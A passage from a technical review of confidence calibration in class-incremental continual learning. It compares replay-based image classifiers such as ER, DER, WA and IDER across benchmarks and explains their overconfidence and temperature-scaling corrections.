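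The error matters to anyone who uses confidence to decide which predictions to check. Serra and Buettner give the example of a hospital whose network keeps learning new kinds of skin lesion and asks for human help with difficult cases. Suppose such a network behaved like the CIFAR-100 one, and staff reviewed only predictions with confidence below 50%. Average confidence on old classes is 75%, so at least half of the old-class predictions would go unreviewed. Only 31 in 100 old-class predictions are right, so at least 19 in 100 would be mistakes that nobody reviewed, and the true number is probably much higher.

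The opening figure of *Calibration of Continual Learning Models* (Li, Piccoli and colleagues, 2024) gives the opposite impression. It illustrates a network whose accuracy on cats falls from task to task while its confidence, according to the caption, "decreases much faster". A well-calibrated network that changed in this way would become underconfident.

The figure is an illustration, and the paper's measurements indicate overconfidence instead, most clearly for a network trained without replay. On CIFAR-100, that network ended with 7.9% accuracy and an ECE of 72.4 points. Confidence can't go below zero, so a bin can't be underconfident by more than its accuracy. Underconfidence can therefore account for at most 7.9 of the 72.4 points, and at least 64.5 must come from overconfidence.

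*Confidence Calibration for Incremental Learning* (Kang, Jo and colleagues, 2020) described an unintended imbalance of confidence between classes when a learner with a limited memory moves to a new task. Such an imbalance is not in itself a calibration error, because a network that classifies 35% of old images and 95% of new ones correctly should be much less confident about the old ones. In replay-trained networks, the difference in confidence is too small. Hwang and colleagues add that the 2020 study dealt mainly with confidence on the latest task.

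### Between no replay and joint training

Li and colleagues measured how much of the miscalibration replay removes. They compared training without replay, ER, Dark Experience Replay++ and joint training on four benchmarks. Besides CIFAR-100 in ten tasks and MNIST in five, they used EuroSAT, which has satellite images of ten types of land in five tasks, and a set of five Atari games. In the Atari benchmark each game is a task, and the network has to predict which action a trained game-playing system would choose. The table gives accuracy, then ECE in points, at the end of training:

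| Benchmark | No replay | ER | Dark Experience Replay++ | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 7.9% / 72.4 | 40.4% / 38.4 | 35.2% / 36.5 | 64.4% / 14.6 |
| MNIST | 19.9% / 70.3 | 91.0% / 3.8 | 92.7% / 2.0 | 93.0% / 4.5 |
| EuroSAT | 19.8% / 76.6 | 80.6% / 11.1 | 77.4% / 11.3 | 91.5% / 4.5 |
| Atari | 20.6% / 34.6 | 29.3% / 48.9 | 32.4% / 12.5 | 55.1% / 2.2 |

On CIFAR-100, replay closes 59% of the gap in ECE between training without replay and joint training, and 58% of the gap in accuracy. These shares are close because average confidence hardly seems to change.

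A network's average confidence can be no higher than its accuracy plus its ECE. It equals that sum if the network is overconfident in every bin, and is close to it if the network is overconfident in nearly every bin. On CIFAR-100 the sums are 80.3% without replay, 78.8% with replay and 79.0% for joint training, so these networks probably had an average confidence of nearly 80% whether they were right 8%, 40% or 64% of the time. Replay improved calibration by raising accuracy while confidence stayed about the same.

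Joint training is not well calibrated either. Its ECE averaged 14.6 points over three runs, though the runs varied a lot (standard deviation 6.2). *MT-CC* also reports that the best-fitting temperature for a separate jointly trained CIFAR-100 model was about 2, which halves every logit. Some of the overconfidence in a replay-trained network would therefore be there even if the network had seen all the data at once.

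Results on the other benchmarks vary a lot with the problem. On MNIST, replay is about as accurate as joint training and just as well calibrated. On Atari, replay raised accuracy by 9 points but worsened calibration, increasing ECE from 34.6 to 48.9. The Atari games share one set of actions, so this is not class-incremental learning and is weak evidence about old and new classes. It does show that replay can raise confidence by more than it raises accuracy.

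Li and colleagues note that Dark Experience Replay++ is known for good calibration, and they partly confirm it. The method is far better calibrated than ER on Atari, but on CIFAR-100 storing the old logits doesn't solve the calibration problem. There, Dark Experience Replay++ has an ECE only 2 points lower than ER's, while the standard deviations across runs are 4 and 6 points, and it is 5 points less accurate.

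### DER is more accurate but still overconfident

DER keeps its old features intact, so one might hope that its confidence on old classes would be more reliable. Hwang and colleagues tested it alongside ER and two replay methods that correct the bias towards new classes, EEIL and WA. The memory held 200 exemplars for CIFAR-10, 2,000 for CIFAR-100 and 4,000 for Tiny ImageNet. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE, before any correction of confidence:

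| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 65.6% / 28.2 | 56.5% / 27.7 | 32.0% / 32.6 |
| EEIL | 77.7% / 15.5 | 60.6% / 22.0 | 37.4% / 29.7 |
| WA | 73.1% / 19.1 | 64.3% / 8.9 | 39.7% / 11.0 |
| DER | 74.5% / 21.8 | 70.0% / 22.4 | 46.6% / 39.0 |

According to the paper's text, DER has the highest expected calibration error (ECE) of the four methods on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but the table shows this only for Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, ER's ECE is 5 points higher than DER's. ER's is also higher when CIFAR-100 is split into twenty tasks, at 29.0 compared with 24.1 for DER.

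DER improves on ER much more in accuracy than in calibration. On CIFAR-100 it is 13.5 points more accurate, but its ECE is only 5.3 points lower. By the same estimate as before, its average confidence is about 92%, compared with 84% for ER. On Tiny ImageNet, DER is nearly 15 points more accurate than ER, but its average confidence is about 21 points higher (86% against 65%), so DER is worse calibrated.

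WA has by far the lowest ECE on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, although DER is more accurate on both. A likely reason is that WA shrinks the new-class logits after training. This lowers the network's confidence whenever it predicts a new class, including the many times it mistakes an image from an old class for one from a new class.

WA's lower ECE does not show that it is well calibrated on old classes. Shrinking the new-class logits makes underconfidence on new classes more likely, which can hide overconfidence on old classes when ECE is pooled over both. WA also loses its advantage on CIFAR-10, where EEIL has a lower ECE.

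ER's ECE on the ten-task CIFAR-100 split is 27.7 points here, 38.4 in the experiments of Li and colleagues and 35.6 in those of Serra and Buettner. The studies used different networks and training settings, but they also averaged differently:

- Hwang and colleagues appear to average over the ten stages of training, which brings the figure down.
- Li and colleagues measure ECE at the end of training.
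- Serra and Buettner also measure at the end, but they compute ECE separately for each task and then take the mean.

When tasks are the same size, the mean of their ECEs is never lower than the ECE of all the images pooled together, because errors on one task can cancel errors on another when the images are pooled. Serra and Buettner's network, which had 45.2% accuracy, was not well calibrated even though it used 4,000 exemplars, twice the usual number.

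### More exemplars

*MT-CC* reports how calibration changes with memory size on the full ImageNet, which the researchers split into ten tasks of 100 classes and learned with a ResNet-18:

| Exemplars | ER accuracy | ER ECE | iCaRL accuracy | iCaRL ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 32.9% | 30.0 | 44.1% | 22.9 |
| 10,000 | 41.2% | 22.5 | 49.3% | 17.9 |
| 20,000 | 49.5% | 16.4 | 54.2% | 12.9 |

Going from 5 to 20 exemplars per class nearly halves ER's ECE. Again, the improvement seems to come almost entirely from accuracy. Accuracy and ECE add up to 63%, 64% and 66% for ER as the memory grows, and to 67% at every memory size for iCaRL. If average confidence is close to these sums, the extra exemplars raised accuracy without lowering confidence. ER would need an accuracy of about 66% to close the remaining gap without becoming less confident.

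Hwang and colleagues also found that smaller memories led to worse calibration on CIFAR-100 (500 to 2,000 exemplars) and Tiny ImageNet (1,000 to 4,000). They attribute this to the loss of accuracy.

That may not be the whole explanation on Tiny ImageNet. Hwang and colleagues report 32.0% accuracy and an ECE of 32.6 for ER with 4,000 exemplars, while *MT-CC* reports 29.4% and 45.7 with 2,000. Accuracy differs by less than 3 points and ECE by 13, so the network with the smaller memory must also have been more confident. Both studies used a ResNet-18 and ten tasks, but their training settings differed, so memory size may not account for all of the difference.

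The way the classes are split also affects calibration. In one *MT-CC* experiment, the network first learned 60 CIFAR-100 classes, then five more in each of eight tasks. ER's ECE was 32.5 points, compared with 27.6 on the usual ten equal tasks, although accuracy was only 1.6 points lower. At the end of training, confidence was high on every task while accuracy varied widely.

Serra and Buettner tested ER on two medical datasets, using 200 exemplars each and putting the rarer classes in later tasks. Accuracy was 77.9% on eight types of blood cell and 49.1% on seven types of skin lesion, but the ECE was 16.5 points on both. The network must have been much less confident on skin lesions, so confidence can drop when a problem is hard, though here it did not drop far enough to match the accuracy.

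### A pre-trained backbone

ER has its lowest error on CIFAR-100 with a pre-trained vision transformer. With ten tasks and 2,000 exemplars, *MT-CC* reports 91.0% accuracy and an ECE of 6.2 points, compared with 56.5% and 27.6 points for a ResNet-32. On ImageNet-R, the transformer reached 79.2% accuracy and an ECE of 10.7 points.

Much of this improvement follows from accuracy alone. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so the transformer, which is right 91% of the time, can't be overconfident by more than 9 points on average. The ResNet-32 is right only 56.5% of the time, so it can be overconfident by as much as 43.5 points. If both networks are overconfident nearly everywhere, the transformer's calibration error is 69% of its maximum and the ResNet-32's is 63%. By this measure, the transformer is no less overconfident than the ResNet-32 relative to its accuracy, and its calibration error is lower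 because it makes fewer mistakes.

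## Why does training on replayed data produce overconfidence?

A network that already classifies an image correctly can still lower its cross-entropy loss by raising its confidence in that answer. For a stored image of an oak with logits of 8 for oak and 6 for maple, doubling both logits raises the confidence from 88% to 98% and cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient never reaches zero, so the logits can keep growing throughout training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* gives this explanation for ordinary networks. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, raising confidence is the main way left to reduce the loss.

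Mistakes limit this growth. If the same oak had logits of 6 for oak and 8 for maple, doubling them would raise the loss from 2.1 to 4.0. Take a simple case with two classes in which every prediction has the same margin $m$ between the two logits, and the network is right on a share $a$ of its training images. Multiplying all logits by $s$ gives the average loss

$$L(s) = -a\ln\sigma(sm) - (1-a)\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(sm)\bigr)$$

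where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(sm) = a$, which means that confidence equals accuracy. If the network is right on 80% of the images, the best confidence is 80%. If it is right on all of them, there is no best value, and the loss keeps falling as $s$ grows.

Cross-entropy therefore calibrates a network to the images it trains on. A replay-trained network classifies almost every exemplar correctly, so the loss pushes its confidence towards 100%. Hwang and colleagues noted the same effect when they considered using the exemplars to choose a temperature. The temperature that minimises the loss on the exemplars is abnormally low, which pushes confidence even closer to 100%.

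### Two thousand passes over one photograph

Hwang and colleagues train their network for 200 passes over the data in each of ten tasks. If an oak image from task 1 stays in the memory to the end, the network trains on it 200 times as new data and 1,800 times as an exemplar, or 2,000 times in all. The network trains on an image that arrives in task 10 only 200 times. Reserving half of every batch for the memory would raise the oak image's total to 4,700.

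These repetitions have diminishing effects. The push on an image's logits is proportional to $1-p$, the probability that the network still gives to wrong answers, and for a large margin this is roughly $e^{-m}$. If the margin grows at a rate $c\,e^{-m}$, then after $t$ passes it is

$$m(t) = \ln\bigl(e^{m_0} + c\,t\bigr)$$

where $m_0$ is the starting margin. Ten times as many passes add at most $\ln 10 = 2.3$ to the margin, enough to cut the remaining doubt from 1% to 0.1%. Hwang and colleagues also used weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero and so slows the growth further.

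The old oak's 2,000 passes are interrupted nine times, however, each time a new task begins. Early training on the new task raises the new-class logits and makes the network less confident on its exemplars. Their loss rises, as Verwimp and colleagues observed, and the growth restarts as the network fits them again, now against ten more classes.

The number of times the network sees each image cannot by itself predict its confidence on unseen images. If it could, test images of old classes would get the highest confidence, but Serra and Buettner found the highest confidence on the newest task. The total number of times the network sees each class also favors the newest task. In task 10, it sees maples, a new class, 100,000 times (500 images, 200 passes) and oaks, an old class, about 4,400 times (22 images, 200 passes). Repetition makes the network very confident about those 22 oak photographs,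 but its confidence on other oaks depends on what they have in common with the 22 and with the maples.

### From stored oaks to unseen ones

Training that increases the logits of training images can also increase those of unseen images, because the network applies the same weights to all images. If training doubles the length of the final layer's weight vectors, it doubles every image's logits, apart from the bias terms. A network that mistook an unseen oak for a maple with 88% confidence would then do so with 98% confidence. The training images don't correct this, because the network already classifies all the oaks in the memory correctly.

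The features of the unseen oak images have also changed. *Uniform Herding* (2026) observes that the backbone changes with every task, so exemplars chosen with an earlier backbone may no longer represent their classes well. It therefore rebuilds the exemplar set after each task.

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, distinguish deep forgetting, where the network's features no longer separate the old classes, from shallow forgetting, where the features still separate them but the final layer misclassifies them. A tiny replay memory is enough to prevent most deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting typically takes a much larger one.

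Their explanation extends neural collapse, a known effect in which the features of all training images of a class shrink towards the class mean late in training. With a small memory, this happens to a handful of exemplars. Lanzillotta and colleagues show that the exemplars then vary in too few directions and that their class means are inflated, so the final layer cannot learn the class's true boundary. In the running example, a ResNet-32 produces 64 features, but 22 stored oak images can vary around their mean in at most 21 directions, so they give the final layer no information about how oaks vary in the other 43.

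Their result concerns the position of class boundaries, but it suggests how confidence could go wrong too. For example, a single feature might separate oaks from maples, with the boundary at 0 and a logit margin that grows by 2 per unit. The stored oaks have all collapsed to 3, so the network gives them a confidence of 99.8%. Real oaks have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so the network classifies 69% of them correctly, with an average confidence of about 88%. The training data would not reveal this 19-point gap, because the loss on the stored oaks is almost zero.

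### Does forgetting alone explain the gap?

*MT-CC* offers a simpler explanation that does not involve memorised exemplars. Forgetting lowers accuracy without a matching drop in the margin between the top two logits, so predictions stay confident as more of them become wrong. In support of this, networks trained without replay, which have no exemplars to memorise, are much worse calibrated than networks trained with it (an ECE of 72.4 points against 38.4 on CIFAR-100).

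The two accounts imply different effects of memory size. If forgetting alone causes the overconfidence, more exemplars should raise accuracy and leave average confidence unchanged, so ECE should fall by about one point for every point of accuracy gained. If memorisation also contributes, confidence on unseen images from old classes should fall as the memory grows, because a larger memory covers more of each class and, where every step draws a fixed number of exemplars, the network sees each one less often.

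*IDER* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for plain replay with a small and a larger memory on three datasets. The last column estimates average confidence by its upper bound, the sum of accuracy and ECE.

| Dataset | Exemplars | Accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 44.5% | 45.5 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 58.8% | 32.7 | 91.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 23.4% | 64.6 | 88.0 |
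| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 40.5% | 45.6 | 86.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 500 | 10.1% | 67.5 | 77.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4,000 | 25.1% | 51.4 | 76.5 |

With the larger memories, accuracy rises by 14 to 17 points and the sum hardly changes, as the forgetting account predicts. *MT-CC* found the same on ImageNet. The memorisation account is still consistent with this result if even the larger memories are small enough to memorise completely, because the logits would then grow about as much at both sizes.

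Forgetting alone doesn't easily explain another result from Liu and colleagues. On Tiny ImageNet with 4,000 exemplars, Dark Experience Replay had a lower accuracy than plain replay (20.4% against 25.1%), but its ECE was 10.5 points, compared with 51.4. These figures imply that its average confidence was at most 31%, while plain replay's was probably around 76%. A network can therefore misclassify four in five images without being highly confident. The two methods differ mainly in their loss on the exemplars. In plain replay, larger logits keep lowering this loss, but in Dark Experience Replay they raise it once they exceed their recorded values.

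Both accounts probably describe part of the same process. Fitting labels, whether on new images or on exemplars, makes the network's predictions confident, and forgetting makes many of those predictions wrong. A network trained without replay is so badly calibrated because it learns to make confident predictions on new images and continues to do so on old images it can no longer recognise. Replay reduces the number of errors, but once the network has memorised its exemplars, training on them no longer produces errors that would lower its confidence.

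An experiment could directly measure how much memorisation adds to overconfidence. In task 10, one network would train on the usual 22 stored oaks, and a second would train on 22 oaks drawn afresh from all 500 in every pass. The class imbalance would be the same, but over 200 passes the second network would train on each oak only about nine times. The second network would probably also be more accurate, so the researchers would have to match the two on old-class accuracy, for example by giving the second one fewer oaks. If the two networks were then equally confident on unseen oaks, memorisation would add nothing to the overconfidence. The second network needs all the old data, which class-incremental learning doesn't allow, but Wu and colleagues and Yan and colleagues also retrained classifiers on all the old data to find out where accuracy was lost.

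The closest evidence comes from Mittal and colleagues, who tested heavy data augmentation, which makes memorisation harder. ECE fell by 8 points and accuracy rose by 5. The difference is only 3 points, though, and augmentation also makes networks less confident in ordinary training.

### Overconfidence grows with the margin

*MT-CC* shows a qualitative difference between class-incremental and joint training. The researchers compared a replay-trained network after the last CIFAR-100 task with a network trained on all 100 classes at once. For each network, they sorted the test images into five equally large groups by the margin between the two highest logits, then compared confidence with accuracy in each group. Overconfidence grew steadily with the margin in the replay-trained network but not in the jointly trained one.

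They also split the images into ten groups and found the best temperature for each group separately. A temperature of 2 means that the logits are twice as large as they should be. The table shows six of the ten groups:

| Margin group | Lowest tenth | 3rd | 5th | 7th | 9th | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| Replay | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.00 | 2.36 | 2.99 | 3.82 |

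Logit growth alone would produce the jointly trained network's overconfidence. All its logits are too large by about the same factor, and dividing them by a single temperature reduces its ECE to 0.9 points. In the replay-trained network, however, the most confident predictions need almost twice as much correction as the moderately confident ones. For example, with two classes and a logit margin of 8, the raw confidence is 99.97%. A temperature of 2.10 lowers it to 98%, and a temperature of 3.82 lowers it to 89%.

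A simple model shows how this pattern can arise. Suppose that above some margin, a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of predictions is wrong however large the margin is. The right confidence is then always $1-\varepsilon$, and the temperature that produces it is

$$T = \frac{m}{\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 10%, calibrating a prediction with a margin of 4 requires a temperature of 1.8, and a margin of 8 requires 3.6. In joint training, most errors lie near a class boundary, where margins are small, but forgetting can produce errors far from any boundary. If the features of an oak from an earlier task now lie in the middle of the maples, the network classifies it as a maple with the same large margin as a real one.

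This measurement therefore favours forgetting as the explanation for the part of the overconfidence that is specific to class-incremental learning. It does not rule out memorisation, which could put unseen oaks on the wrong side of the boundary in the first place.

The margin did not fully explain the overconfidence. When the researchers split the high-margin half of the images again by confidence, the more confident images needed a temperature of 3.32 and the others 2.26. In the jointly trained network, the two temperatures were 2.03 and 1.94.

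### Why adding backbones does not cure it

DER is badly overconfident even though it freezes its old backbones, which keeps the old features from drifting. Its logits still grow because its classifier and newest backbone train on the same exemplars as plain replay, and the network classifies almost all of them correctly.

The structure of the network may add to the overconfidence, because each logit is the sum of contributions from every backbone. Suppose that after task 10, each of the ten backbones adds 1 to the logit margin of oak over maple on a stored photo of an oak. The total margin is 10, and the confidence is above 99.99%. That confidence might be justified if the backbones provided independent evidence, but all ten were trained on this same photo. On an unseen image, the contributions can also add up to a large margin for the wrong class.

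The final phase of training, which refits DER's classifier on a small balanced set, also makes the model more overconfident. With ResNet-32 backbones, the classifier has 640 inputs in task 10, so it can easily fit about 22 images per class. Once it fits them, it can lower the loss only by making its logits larger.

*MT-CC* lists a temperature of 5 among its settings for this phase. If the training loss divides the logits by 5 and prediction does not, a margin of 11 between two classes would shrink to 2.2 during training, giving 90% confidence, but would give 99.998% at test time. Part of DER's overconfidence could then be a side effect of a setting meant to improve accuracy. Other researchers could check this by retraining the classifier without the temperature.

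### What happens when the training changes

If logit growth on exemplars matters, limiting it during training should lower confidence as well as ECE. The table compares several changes with plain replay on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. Li and colleagues ran the first two comparisons, Hwang and colleagues the next two, and Liu and colleagues the last three, with 2,000 exemplars. Each cell gives the figure for plain replay, then the figure with the change. The sum again approximates average confidence.

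| Change | Accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy regularisation | 40.4% → 40.4% | 38.4 → 39.3 | 79 → 80 |
| Dark Experience Replay++ | 40.4% → 35.2% | 38.4 → 36.5 | 79 → 72 |
| EEIL | 56.5% → 60.6% | 27.7 → 22.0 | 84 → 83 |
| WA | 56.5% → 64.3% | 27.7 → 8.9 | 84 → 73 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 40.5% → 50.1% | 45.6 → 10.8 | 86 → 61 |
| BFP | 40.5% → 57.4% | 45.6 → 9.3 | 86 → 67 |
| IDER | 40.5% → 56.6% | 45.6 → 12.9 | 86 → 69 |

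**Entropy regularisation** looks like the most direct test. It penalises peaked predictions by subtracting $\lambda H$ from the loss, where $H$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. It had almost no effect on replay, including on the other three benchmarks, where it changed replay's ECE by less than 2 points.

The strength of the penalty may explain this. With two classes, the loss on a correctly classified image stops falling when

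$$m\,p = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

where $p$ is the confidence. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the margin stops at about 2.2 and the confidence at 90%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the margin can grow to 10, which leaves the network practically certain. Li and colleagues chose the settings of each method by model selection on each benchmark. Their penalty did not improve joint training on CIFAR-100 either (15.9 points, against 14.6 without it). So it was probably too weak to limit the logits, and its failure says little about whether logit growth causes the overconfidence.

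Storing old logits gave a gain of only 2 points in Li and colleagues' study, well within the variation between runs, but nearly 35 in Liu and colleagues' study. The studies used different networks and optimisers, and they also tested different versions of the method. Li and colleagues used Dark Experience Replay++, which adds a cross-entropy loss on the exemplars' labels, and that loss brings back the incentive to enlarge the logits. This explanation fits both results, but it is a guess, because no study here has compared the two versions' calibration in one setup.

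EEIL, which fine-tunes on a balanced set and uses distillation, lowered ECE by almost 6 points. Its accuracy rose by about 4 points, which accounts for most of that drop, so the network became only slightly less confident.

**WA** had a much larger effect, and it kept its lead when Hwang and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into twenty tasks (7.4 points, against 29.0 for plain replay). Shrinking the new-class logits can lower confidence a great deal even where the prediction stays wrong. Suppose the network gives an image of an oak a logit of 5 for oak and 9 for maple, a new class, so it predicts maple with 98% confidence. If WA multiplies the maple logit by 2/3, it becomes 6, and the network still predicts maple but with 73% confidence. But WA also uses distillation during training, so shrinking the logits may not account for the whole effect.

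By contrast, BiC, which also adjusts only the new-class logits, still had an ECE of 34.2 points in *MT-CC* after the researchers fitted a temperature on images from the newest task. This was the worst result among the five replay methods they calibrated this way.

### IDER and CIFNet

IDER takes its name from idempotence, the property that applying a function twice gives the same result as applying it once. Liu and colleagues add a second input to the middle of a ResNet-18. This input holds either a guess at the label or a neutral signal meaning "no guess". For each new image or exemplar, the network predicts the class, usually without being given the label, and then predicts it again with its first prediction as the second input. It is trained to match the true label both times.

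The other new part is a distillation loss. For new images and exemplars, the current network makes a prediction, and a frozen copy from the end of the previous task receives the image together with that prediction. The loss is the squared difference between the two outputs:

$$L_{\text{ide}} = \sum_x \bigl\|f_t(x, 0) - f_{t-1}\bigl(x, f_t(x,0)\bigr)\bigr\|_2^2$$

Here $f_t$ is the current network, $f_{t-1}$ the frozen copy and 0 the neutral signal. The loss tends to be large when the first prediction is wrong. Liu and colleagues tested this on a network trained on the first CIFAR-100 task, and its answers changed much more when they gave it an incorrect guess. Freezing the copy matters because a single network could reduce the difference by making its second answer as wrong as its first.

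IDER improved replay at every memory size tested. With 500 exemplars on CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 64.6 to 13.7 points and accuracy rose from 23.4% to 44.8%. Without the new losses, the modified network was no more accurate than an ordinary one. IDER's predictions were also spread more evenly over the tasks.

IDER reduces calibration error less when it is added to a method that is already better calibrated. BFP, which distils old features through a learned linear layer, had an ECE of 9.3 points with 2,000 exemplars, and adding IDER lowered it to 8.3. IDER is one of several methods in this study that tie the network to its own earlier outputs or features, and these methods seem to calibrate it well. IDER changes too many things at once to show which of them lowers confidence.

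The word "calibrated" in *CIFNet*'s title refers to bias correction, and the paper does not report an ECE. CIFNet freezes a pre-trained backbone and stores 2,000 feature vectors instead of images. Instead of using gradient descent, it computes the final layer's weights directly with a formula for weighted ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights).

CIFNet keeps the weights of old classes fixed. It trains only the new classes' output units on the stored features, so that they learn not to respond to old images, and it gives each stored feature more weight because there are few of them. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, final accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 37.6% without the extra weight and 24.7% without the stored features. So even when features never change, new output units respond strongly to old images unless their training includes some.

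CIFNet's design removes two of the suspected causes of overconfidence. Old features cannot drift, and training does not push the logits to grow without limit. CIFNet replaces the labels 0 and 1 with $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ and converts these into finite target logits. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the targets would be about −4.6 and 4.6, and a logit of 9 would count as an error. Measuring the network's ECE on old and new classes would show whether finite targets are enough to keep confidence in line with accuracy.

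## How can confidence be corrected without validation data for old classes?

If a network's logits are too large, the simplest correction is to shrink them after training. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose an image has logits of 6 for oak, 2 for maple and 1 for bus. The softmax gives oak a confidence of 0.98. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 3 gives 2, 0.67 and 0.33, and the confidence falls to 0.69. Oak still has the highest logit, so the prediction and the network's accuracy stay the same. A very high temperature brings the confidence close to $1/K$ for $K$ classes, and a temperature near zero brings it close to 1.

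Researchers choose the temperature by holding some images out of training, freezing the network's weights and finding the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on those images. The search takes a fraction of a second. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which introduced temperature scaling for calibration, the method cut the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on ordinary CIFAR-100 from 16.5 to 1.3 points. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix of learned weights, raised the ECE to 25.5 points because the matrix has 10,000 weights for 100 classes and overfitted the 5,000 held-out images.

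Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $1/T$ to zero shows what determines the best temperature:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_c p_{i,c}\,z_{i,c}$$

The left side is the average logit of the true class. The right side is the average logit over all classes, weighted by the probability the network gives each class. Mistakes lower the left side, so the temperature has to rise, moving probability to classes with lower logits, until the two sides are equal. The fitted temperature therefore depends on how often the network misclassifies the held-out images, and by how much.

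The original method assumes that held-out and test images come from the same distribution. In class-incremental learning, the learner has no held-out images of the old classes, only exemplars it has already trained on. It can hold back some images of the new task.

### Why exemplars and new images both mislead

Fitting a temperature on the exemplars fails for the same reason that training on them makes the network overconfident. The network classifies nearly all of them correctly, so lowering the temperature toward zero keeps reducing the loss. For the image with logits 6, 2 and 1, the loss is 0.37 at a temperature of 3, 0.025 at 1 and 0.0004 at 0.5.

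A few misclassified exemplars would stop the temperature from falling further, but it would still be too low. With two classes and the same margin for every prediction, the best temperature makes confidence equal to accuracy on the exemplars. One mistake in a thousand exemplars would therefore leave the network 99.9% confident about every image, including the old-class images it usually gets wrong.

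Held-out images of the new task are a better source because the network has not trained on them. But the network makes few mistakes on new classes, so a temperature fitted to these images is too low for old classes. Suppose the margin is 4, and the network is right on 95% of new images and 60% of old ones. The best temperature is then 1.4 for the new images and 9.9 for the old ones. At 1.4, the network would be 95% confident about old images too, which is 35 points too high.

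Hwang and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-100 by holding back 500 images of each new task. Fitting the temperature to these images lowered the ECE of ER from 27.7 to 16.3 points, so more than half of the error remained. As tasks accumulated, this temperature moved further from the one fitted to test images of all classes. More flexible corrections did no better when fitted to the same held-back images. Ensemble temperature scaling, which blends corrected and uncorrected outputs, reached 16.8 points, and isotonic regression, which fits a stepwise curve from confidence to accuracy, reached 17.5. The choice of images seems to matter more here than the form of the correction.

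*MT-CC* reports almost the same figure, 16.1 points, for the new-task temperature in the same set-up. Serra and Buettner found practically no gain from scaling, which lowered the average ECE per task from 35.6 to 35.4 points.

### A second memory for calibration

The obvious remedy is to keep some old images that the network never trains on. Replayed Calibration, from Li and colleagues, stores them in a second memory used for calibration. Before training on each task, the learner sets aside some images for validation, and after training it moves a few of them into this memory. After task 6, for example, it fits the temperature on the validation images from task 6 and the stored images from tasks 1 to 5. The method also works with vector scaling, which gives each class's logit its own multiplier and offset.

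The results for replay on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks have to be read with accuracy and ECE side by side:

| Correction | Images used to fit it | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.4% | 38.4 |
| Temperature scaling | Newest task | 23.2% | 23.7 |
| Temperature scaling | Newest task and calibration memory | 15.3% | 14.6 |
| Vector scaling | Newest task | 35.0% | 50.1 |
| Vector scaling | Newest task and calibration memory | 46.8% | 26.0 |

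Temperature scaling with Replayed Calibration has the lowest ECE in the table, matching the 14.6 points of joint training without any correction. But joint training classified 64.4% of the test images correctly, and the temperature-scaled network only 15.3%. This network classifies poorly, and its confidence is suitably low, averaging at most 30%, the sum of its accuracy and its ECE.

Dividing the logits by a temperature cannot change a prediction, so the loss of accuracy must have another cause. Li and colleagues kept the learned temperature while training on the next task. If the temperature is 3, the loss is computed from logits a third of their size, and the network has to triple its logits to reach its old confidence. The gradient on each logit is also a third as large. If the network becomes overconfident again by the end of the task, the next temperature has to be higher still. If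 each task multiplied the temperature by 1.5, it would reach about 58 after ten tasks.

This is the most likely cause, since accuracy also fell when the temperature came from the newest task alone, but it may not be the only one. Li and colleagues chose the training settings separately for each type of correction, so the networks in the table may differ in other ways. The 15.3% also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. On their other three benchmarks, replay with the same combination stayed within 3 points of its uncorrected accuracy or exceeded it, and its ECE fell on all three.

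Ordinary temperature scaling avoids the problem by applying the temperature only to predictions and using $T = 1$ for training. When Serra and Buettner used Replayed Calibration this way, ECE on CIFAR-100 dropped from 35.6 to 10.0 points with no change in accuracy. Their calibration memory held 4,000 images, as many as the replay memory.

Vector scaling can change predictions. When it is fitted on data that includes images of old classes, it can raise the logits of those classes relative to new ones, much as BiC does with its two parameters. This probably explains why accuracy rose by 6 points. When it is fitted only on images from the newest task, lowering the logits of old classes reduces the fitting loss, and both accuracy and ECE got worse.

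In one combination, with Dark Experience Replay++ and Replayed Calibration, matrix scaling lowered ECE on CIFAR-100 from 36.5 to 8.5 points, and accuracy rose from 35.2% to 37.3%.

### What held-out images cost

Old images reserved for calibration can't be used for replay. Hwang and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy on CIFAR-100 by reserving a quarter of the 2,000-image memory for validation. ER's average accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 56.3% when it trained on all the exemplars. They call this 2.7-point drop comparable to EEIL's gain over ER, although EEIL gains about 4 points in their results.

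Reserving a quarter of the exemplars may be more than necessary. The 500 reserved images amount to just five per class by the end of training, but a temperature is a single number, so it can be estimated reasonably well from even fewer images. BiC holds out a tenth of its exemplars to fit two parameters.

Holding out new images lowers accuracy much less, because the learner has 5,000 of them in each task. When Hwang and colleagues increased the number held out from 100 to 1,000 per task, average accuracy fell from 57.0% to 56.1%, a change not much larger than the variation between runs.

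### How T-CIL makes exemplars look unseen

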